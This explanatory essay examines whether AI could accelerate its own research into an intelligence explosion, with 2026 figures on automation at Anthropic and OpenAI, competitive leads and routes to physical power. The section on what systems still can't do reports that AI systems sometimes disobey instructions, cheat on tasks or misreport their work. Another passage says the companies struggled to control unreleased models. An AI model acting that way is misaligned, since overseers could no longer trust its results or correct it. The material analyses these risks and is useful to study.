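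One reply is that small experiments can stand in for large ones. Researchers already predict some properties of large models from much smaller ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve these predictions. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. But it makes the largest training runs more effective by the same factor, so if experiments have to grow in proportion to those runs, the company can't run more experiments than before.

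A less extreme assumption is that labour can partly replace computing, but that computing carries about two-thirds of the weight in research. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would divide the effective value of r by three. Their estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, and the others would also drop below 1. The headline range of 1.2 to 1.9 therefore supports an explosion only if a shortage of chips holds research back much less than this assumption implies.

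A computing bottleneck could still leave room for a large burst of progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula in which computing and labour are moderately hard to substitute for each other. In that case, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers could make software progress only about 30 times as fast, though a year's worth of progress would then take less than two weeks.

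### Data and tasks that resist automation

AI companies have trained their models largely on internet text, and the supply of new text is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028. Human demonstrations may also become less useful once AI systems exceed human ability. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly solved these problems by letting a model make its own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an AI system can change training code, run it and measure the effect.

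Biology and many other subjects give slower and noisier feedback than AI research does, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts less acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive. An explosion might therefore produce AI that is extraordinarily good at improving AI but much less capable elsewhere. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a narrow acceleration. This matters for the fear that a small group could take control, because cutting training costs would not by itself give a company's owners better political or military judgement.

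Even within AI research, some tasks may remain too hard for AI. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could become at most ten times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly.

This limit might matter less if the human share kept shrinking. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek studied the problem in a July 2026 paper on feedback loops between different kinds of research. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion even while some tasks resist automation. The method, which Cunningham and colleagues also use, adds up the effects of all the loops. Several loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration may be strong enough together. The result is only indirect support for an explosion on fixed chips, because it includes improvements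 in hardware.

Tadepalli's model does hold the chips fixed. For progress to accelerate, both the efficiency of AI on tasks it can already do and the share of tasks it can do at all must improve fast enough. To estimate the second, he uses a measure from METR, which evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of long and short tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work left to people.

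After removing the part of this trend that came from more computing power, he finds that the human share of the work shrinks more than fast enough at his central estimate. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of his simulations. However, the mix of tasks comes from 96 test problems and may not resemble the work inside an AI company. A task's length may also be a poor guide to its difficulty. Ord points out that a system could complete routine computer tasks of any length and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience.

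Progress might instead come in what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of the research process than others. Suppose it works on the low-level programs that run calculations on chips, and these already achieve 50% of their maximum efficiency. AI can then at most double their efficiency. Progress would accelerate while such gains lasted, then slow when other parts of the process became the limit. Someone who measured r during a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

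### Training time and parallel work

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and the new model can't help with research until it is trained. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a trained model instead of starting again, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

The growth model ignores such delays by treating feedback as continuous, as if every improvement went straight back into research. In practice, AI systems improve their successors in rounds, and Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. He shows that the generation time determines whether growth can head towards infinity at a definite date, as it does in the worked example.

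In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case in which AI that improves AI would accelerate. Suppose AIs do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if each improvement takes at least some minimum time, whether a month or a minute, only a finite number can happen by any given date. Their total is then finite, however large each finite improvement is.

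Growth can still be faster than exponential under these conditions. Ord thinks an extreme explosion is more likely to take this form, because generation times seem very unlikely to shrink towards zero. In the scenario he sketches as plausible, progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. The growth rate then climbs as AI takes over the work and generation times get shorter. When they can't get any shorter, progress continues at a new and much higher exponential rate, then levels off as it approaches some limit.

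He also warns that measuring returns over a limited period can't settle whether growth would head to infinity, because that depends on how growth behaves at every later level of ability. An intelligence measure might grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after without reaching infinity at any definite date. His paper also uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both versions have their dividing line at 1, but the numbers are not comparable. The accelerating case in the worked example has an r of 1.5 by Chan and colleagues' definition and 1.2 by Ord's.

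The growth model also places no firm limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it allows almost any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford couldn't do this, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, but extra researchers in the model still always add some progress.

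The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an alternative model in which adding researchers speeds up progress at first but soon has almost no effect until the software itself improves. He developed the idea in a July 2026 paper on the limits of parallel research, which Chan and colleagues cite when they warn that the usual models may fail for extremely large workforces. Economists tested those models on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an explosion would involve. Trammell's version is more realistic, but Ho and Whitfill note that it is harder to estimate from data.

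These limits on time and parallel work are a stronger argument against AI becoming superintelligent in an afternoon than against it making years of progress in months. Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year and could be dangerous.

### The loop before full automation

Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent path to a software intelligence explosion, consistent with the evidence. This claim is fairly modest, because much of the evidence is also consistent with no explosion. Their calculations of r assume that AI already does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration while people still do part of the work.

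Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Past data suggest that when training becomes about 2.7 times as efficient, the best models gain about 6.5 points. Research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must then raise the productivity of AI research by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

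Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual effect has been 9% since AI agents that write code came into use. They base this on reported gains in engineers' productivity, which are hard to interpret, and their other inputs are also uncertain. On these figures, AI was speeding up its own development, but not yet enough for the acceleration to continue without more people or chips. The effect of each point has been rising, however, and they think gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

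## How far has AI research been automated by late 2026?

The growth models in the last section mostly assume that AI already does all the work of building its successors. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how close they were to this. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic and runs a growing share of the experiments at both companies, but people still choose the problems, correct the AI partway through long tasks and decide which results to trust.

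### Code

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark in June 2026, is the source of the best-known figure. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure is based on lines of code, so a hundred lines of routine cleanup count as much as a hundred lines that change how a model learns. It also doesn't measure how much faster the company works, since someone still has to describe each task and review the result.

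The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents more than doubled what individual researchers achieve.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, than without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expected the truth to be somewhat lower. People are poor judges of such gains. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed it. In METR's own survey, technical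 workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They also cite a 2025 study in which AI made experienced programmers less productive.

### Research

A more direct measure comes from a September 2026 Anthropic report by Favaro and P. Wright. According to Chan and colleagues' account of the report, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. That is very fast growth, but the share doesn't measure how much research sped up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74%.

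AI does best when someone else has set the goal and success is easy to measure. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

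The company has also tried a more open problem, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Without good supervision, the stronger model performs below its potential, and the aim was to close this gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. A team of AI agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

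Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, then asked its models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged the answers. It rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The models may therefore be useful for catching researchers' mistakes well before they can replace researchers.

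OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached this goal. In mid-August, the company's AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than people worked. This measures only time spent, so an agent pursuing a bad idea can add as much to the total as one that finds something useful.

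OpenAI also recorded more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had grown significantly too. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. In more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, a human had to intervene at least once. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects overall progress to rise less than these measures of activity, because its researchers will spend more of their time on tasks that are hard to automate. Anthropic already has this problem, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

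### What the systems still can't do

According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done. These faults are a bigger problem in research than in a benchmark, because someone has to find them before the next experiment builds on a false result.

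High test scores can hide such problems. SWE-bench Verified gives AI systems real software bugs to fix and checks the fixes with automatic tests. When METR asked the software's maintainers to review fixes that had passed, they would have rejected roughly half. In November 2026, Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard the group expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the group's own capabilities index.

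Epoch's result is a reason to doubt that research output rises as much as benchmark scores do. However, its tasks differ from training a frontier model, and a system that performs worse than an employee can still save that employee a lot of time.

### Is AI improving faster?

If automation is speeding up AI research, new models should be improving faster. METR examined this at Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of the question so far, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

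The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score from the last section. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and that date (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

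Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI training works best. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If that means 80% of the additional speed, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

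Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies were also using more reinforcement learning at the time. One index showed no acceleration. It was based on a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not been training for. Anthropic's recent gains could likewise be larger on the kinds of task its training emphasises.

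Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. The company wrote in the filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her case is reasonable on the central estimate, but it's far from certain because the plausible range for the speedup starts near 1, which would mean almost no acceleration.

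### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training and before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Researchers often express it as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. Unlike most benchmarks, pretraining loss doesn't rely on a set of questions that models can eventually all get right.

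In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published perplexity figures for the company's models and proposed that developers use them in shared safety standards. The data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity. The logarithm fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling 2% a year to falling 14% a year.

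This striking change need not come from automated research. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it solved the problem and released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. On this account, the line is steep because the company was applying a backlog of human ideas with more computing power than it could use before. The data cover only a few models over less than a year, which is too little to rule this out. If the explanation is correct, the decline should slow once the backlog runs out.

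Broader measures of ability don't show the same break in trend for OpenAI. To explain this, METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki with his company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a developer could easily game loss, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining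 loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also reported that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to the recent growth in ability. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. This affects estimates of r, the returns to research effort, because outside researchers usually calculate software progress as the growth in ability that growth in computing can't explain. If they overestimated the growth in computing, they underestimated software progress, and r could be higher than they thought. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

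Some of this software progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment was far below frontier scale, but if large models behave similarly, an AI system that writes excellent code will speed up progress much less unless it can also find or make better data. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering training text gives a one-time gain, while AI could keep designing new tasks for reinforcement learning.

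### The threshold for self-sustaining growth

Doubling the pace of research once is different from starting an acceleration that feeds itself. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for the second as a product of three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

With the values from the last section, each point must add at least 15% to research productivity. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

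They estimated the actual gain from the fourfold increase in output that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over those 16 points gives about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15% per point, the total gain would have been more than ninefold.

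The 9% is a high estimate in one way, since the staff probably overestimated their gains and labour is only part of research effort. But it is also an average over more than a year, so if most of the gain came with the last few points, each point could now have a much larger effect.

The 15% is no firmer. It assumes that software efficiency triples each year, and Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates. Keeping the rest of their inputs the same, the threshold changes as follows:

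| Improvement in efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (pretraining only) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough. However, the calculation assumes that research effort triples each year, and effort may now be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort were growing fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would rise to about 23%. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Present gains are within a factor of two or three of the threshold, but it is unclear from the data whether they are above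 or below it.

### From a faster pace to an explosion

The second link of the chain requires years of progress to arrive in months. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic makes two years of progress in one, a real acceleration but well short of that. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period. But one doubling of the pace, measured mostly on well-defined tasks at a single company, is too little evidence for a confident extrapolation.

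None of these measurements comes from a company with a fixed stock of chips, either. Worldwide AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. So the evidence that AI speeds up research comes from a period when computing capacity and staff were also growing. Whether AI could keep speeding up research without new hardware depends partly on how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and on how much of each technical advance AI produced. The companies could publish both, but so far they have released only fragments.

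## Would the leader pull far ahead of everyone else?

A small group can gain unusual power from faster AI progress only if one company or state gets far ahead and stays there long enough to use its lead. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other over the last couple of years. But she argues that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI greatly accelerates AI research.

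### How months could turn into years

We can measure a lead by how many months a follower needs to reach the leader's present level, or by how much better the leader's system is today. When progress accelerates, each month brings more improvement, so the gap in capability grows even if the follower stays the same number of months behind.

The accelerating case from the growth model, in which the pace reaches tenfold after two and a half years, shows how large this effect could be. The pace t years after full automation is 1/(1 − 0.36t) times what it was at the start. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path four months later. The gap is then whatever progress the leader made in its latest four months. Once both companies are accelerating, this comes to

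gap = (1/0.36) · ln[(1 − 0.36(t − 1/3)) / (1 − 0.36t)]

in years of progress at the starting pace.

| Time since full automation | Leader's pace | Worth of a four-month lead, at the starting pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 4 months |
| 1 year | 1.6 times | about 6 months |
| 2 years | 3.6 times | about 1 year |
| 2.5 years | 10 times | about 2 years |

Software in this example initially improves sixfold a year, so the leader's software starts out about 1.8 times as efficient as the rival's. After two and a half years it is about 50 times as efficient. With equal chips, the leader could then run 50 AI researchers for each one of the rival's. On the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use, the tenfold pace would arrive after only 17 months, and a four-month lead would be worth a little under two years by then.

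The calculation assumes that the follower takes the same path as the leader and stays the same length of time behind. It also assumes that the follower has as many chips as the leader, learns nothing from the leader's work and suffers no interference. If progress sped up tenfold and then held that pace, a four-month lead would settle at 40 months' worth of progress at the original pace. If both companies then reached a limit on how good software can get, the follower would catch up four months after the leader got there. A company could therefore be 50 times ahead and still have only a few months to make its advantage permanent.

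Cotra sees a good chance that if a company leads by a few months around the time AI matches human researchers, it would quickly build AI vastly more powerful than all its competitors' systems. The police and the military might then have to depend on that company's AI for protection against the same AI. She adds that this depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. At the acceleration METR has measured at Anthropic, 1.9 times the old pace, a four-month lead equals about seven and a half months of progress at the old pace, a gap competitors can still hope to close.

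### How followers keep up

Hanson thought leaks of information would keep competitors close together, and AI companies leak a lot of it. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks how far companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can make up the difference by copying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies followed within months, some of them using several times less computing power for training. Just knowing that something is possible helps competitors, because they can pursue it with more confidence.

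Researchers also change employers and take their knowledge with them. But they move to the richest companies as well as away from them, and the leaders can read what everyone else publishes. Copying closes a gap only if the follower gains more from it than the leader does. It also takes time, because a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. In those three months, a leader moving at a steady ten times today's pace would make as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

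Training on a rival's outputs helps followers more clearly. A company collects answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar ones. About 4 billion tokens are enough to do this with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of training on Claude's answers, may have collected 100 billion tokens. The copies are worse than the original, especially small ones. On a test of advanced science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Ho tentatively guesses that the technique makes up for much, but not all, of a tenfold shortage of computing power.

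Stealing a model would be quicker, since anyone who has its weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model itself. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of the views of the former OpenAI researcher who led work on that scenario, China is quite likely to steal the weights of a leading American model. Security experts at the top companies reportedly assume that state spies have already got in. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that China had a clear path to being competitive unless American AI companies drastically improved their security.

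However, a stolen model stops improving unless the thief can improve it. When the leader's pace in the example reaches ten times today's, a copy stolen two months earlier would be behind by as much progress as takes about 16 months at today's pace. The thief would also need enough chips to run it on a large scale.

### How far behind are open models?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best public evidence of how quickly capabilities spread. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By comparison, scores rose from 129 for the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to 158 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a rate of about 40 points every two years.

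Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at around three months in October 2025, so the overall lag had changed little by the following May. More recent results cover narrower skills. Open models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test in September 2026 and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. These figures measure different things from the earlier ones, so they don't establish that the lag is growing.

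AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that open models are catching up with closed ones in cybersecurity. It tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and put it four to seven months behind the best closed models. Its earlier internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity when it was released, but judged it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

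These results are compatible. On AISI's shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from February. But in April, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. A follower can therefore match a leader's earlier model within months and still be far less capable than the leader's latest one.

*How far behind are open models*, from the team that runs the private benchmark WeirdML, estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's average, four months would become seven or eight. The paper acknowledges that some companies hosting open models run them poorly, which could exaggerate the difference. The gap now matters less in practice for many tasks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) considers GLM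 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the coding and agent work behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every frontier model in that period came from the United States. The lead over a rival country is therefore somewhat longer than the lead over a rival company, but still much shorter than the time most countries would need to build a new weapon or reform an army.

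### Chips and secrecy

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In the growth model, a difference this large matters much more than a head start of a few months. In the worked example, where λ is 0.6, a company with half as many chips can run half as many AI researchers, so from the same starting point it progresses about two-thirds as fast. It would need 3.8 years to make the progress its rival makes in 2.5. A company with a tenth of the chips would need about ten years.

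This leaves out copying, which would help the poorer company, and the need for chips to run experiments, which would hold it back further. Ho expects AI-assisted research to widen the gap even if the ratio of chips stays the same, because richer companies can put more of the best AI to work on their own research. Ho doubts that China will narrow the gap much in the next two or three years, given American export controls and the difficulty of expanding its own chip production. After that, China's prospects are harder to predict.

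A leader can also stop releasing its best models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on November 24, 2026 that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. An unreleased version of Claude had already helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

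Their reason was safety, since the companies had struggled to control these models in tests. Some people favoured selling products made with the strongest models while keeping the models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Whatever a company's motive, keeping its best models internal would make it harder for others to catch up. Rivals couldn't train on the models' answers and outsiders couldn't test them, while the company's own researchers would still have their help. Chan and colleagues warn that much of AI research could become automated without anyone outside noticing. The published lags compare only released models, so an open model four months behind the best public model is further behind the best internal one.

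Cotra thinks a company with exclusive access to a vast superintelligent workforce could plausibly develop weapons that threaten even the US military. One of her two proposed remedies would require companies to sell any model they use themselves. A company that keeps its best model to itself also gives up revenue that could pay for more chips.

### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to switch sooner to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials saw no immediate threat. But according to *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (TechSpot, 2026), the agency said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic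 systems.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company had made its discovery in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They don't affect the newer American standards for quantum-resistant encryption, and the companies described them as no immediate threat to the public.

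The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards. They also haven't made clear whether the findings break those standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

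Anthropic had been more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two improved attacks that the company's researchers found with an earlier model, neither of which affected systems in use. Publishing harmless findings and withholding dangerous ones makes sense, but it means the most important abilities are the ones outsiders learn the least about.

This is the clearest case so far of private companies holding a strategic capability before the public knew it existed. They reported what they found, but a company with other aims could have kept quiet. Organisations replace cryptography slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing it in their own systems several years from now, and have brought that forward to the first half of 2027. A company only a few months ahead in finding weaknesses could therefore have an advantage for years, provided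 nobody else found them or raised the alarm.

But another company also found weaknesses, so if one had said nothing, the other's report would still have given defenders a reason to switch. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and their announcement may help others find weaknesses by confirming that they exist.

The case is weaker evidence that rivals will always stay close. Without the dates, we can't tell whether the discoveries were days or months apart, and the companies haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. Having two discoverers also didn't give anyone else access. For a time, two companies and the US government had knowledge that the rest of the world lacked. Competition can stop one leader from dominating the others and still leave them all far ahead of everyone else.

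### When a lead would be decisive

A lead is decisive if the leader can use it to do something lasting before a competitor catches up. Breaking into poorly defended computers, for example, might take only hours or days, but building large numbers of weapons could take longer than the lead lasts. The most useful actions for the leader would be those that extend the lead, such as getting more chips, stopping leaks or sabotaging a rival's research.

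At the present pace, a company a few months ahead of another top company might win customers or make a discovery first, but its competitor would probably soon have similar abilities. A decisive lead would become much more plausible if progress sped up several-fold and the leader also had far more chips and kept its best models secret. Rivals that noticed might act before they fell behind. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of one state gaining a decisive military lead could push others to threaten or take pre-emptive action. A hidden lead could be more dangerous because rivals would have less reason to react.

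On the evidence so far, a few companies seem more likely to move ahead of the rest of the world together than one company does to leave all the others behind. That would make it harder for a single company to dominate the world, but it would do less to protect a country whose own institutions had fallen behind. Open models that are four months behind the best ones will be little help to a court, a parliament or a police force that has not learned to use them.

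## How would superior intelligence become power over the physical world?

An actor that is years ahead in AI research still has to make other people obey, or at least stop them from resisting. Some definitions of intelligence leave out this step. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin achieved his goals because a party, a police force and an army carried out his orders. Defining superintelligence as a system that reliably achieves its goals would leave open whether better thinking is enough to produce one. A more useful question is what a group could do with AI that thinks far better than people but starts with no special power over anything.

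### A century of research in a decade

New technology is the most direct way to turn intelligence into physical power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the growth equation from the software models to technology in general, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Those values put r at about 0.3, so technology as a whole would not accelerate through its own feedback, as software might. The acceleration comes from faster growth in research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In the paper's conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for the decade after it matches human effort, or about ten million times in total. According to the model, that decade would bring more than 300 years of progress at today's rate.

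Research also needs laboratories and time to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. They calculate that if physical work and equipment carry 30% of the weight in research and don't grow at all, cognitive effort has to grow about 43% faster to sustain the same pace. The calculation assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment.

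In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more pessimistic model, suggested by Philip Trammell, in which each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same fixed amount to the growth rate. Ten million times as many researchers would then raise productivity growth from 1.5% a year to about 20%, not far above the 15% needed for a century of progress in a decade. The model also ignores the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear on these assumptions, but they still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

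A large technological lead would matter enormously in war. An army equipped as in 1925 would have little chance against a modern one, because engineers have since developed jet aircraft, radar, reconnaissance satellites and the atomic bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. A government could also use it to design weapons without recruiting thousands of scientists, any of whom might refuse to help or reveal the project, though it would still have to build the weapons.

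### Robots that build factories

Human labour limits how fast industry can grow, because machines need workers to run them and a country can't manufacture workers. An industrial explosion would begin if AI and robots could replace nearly all workers. Robots would then mine materials, build factories and assemble more robots, and each round of growth would make the next one larger.

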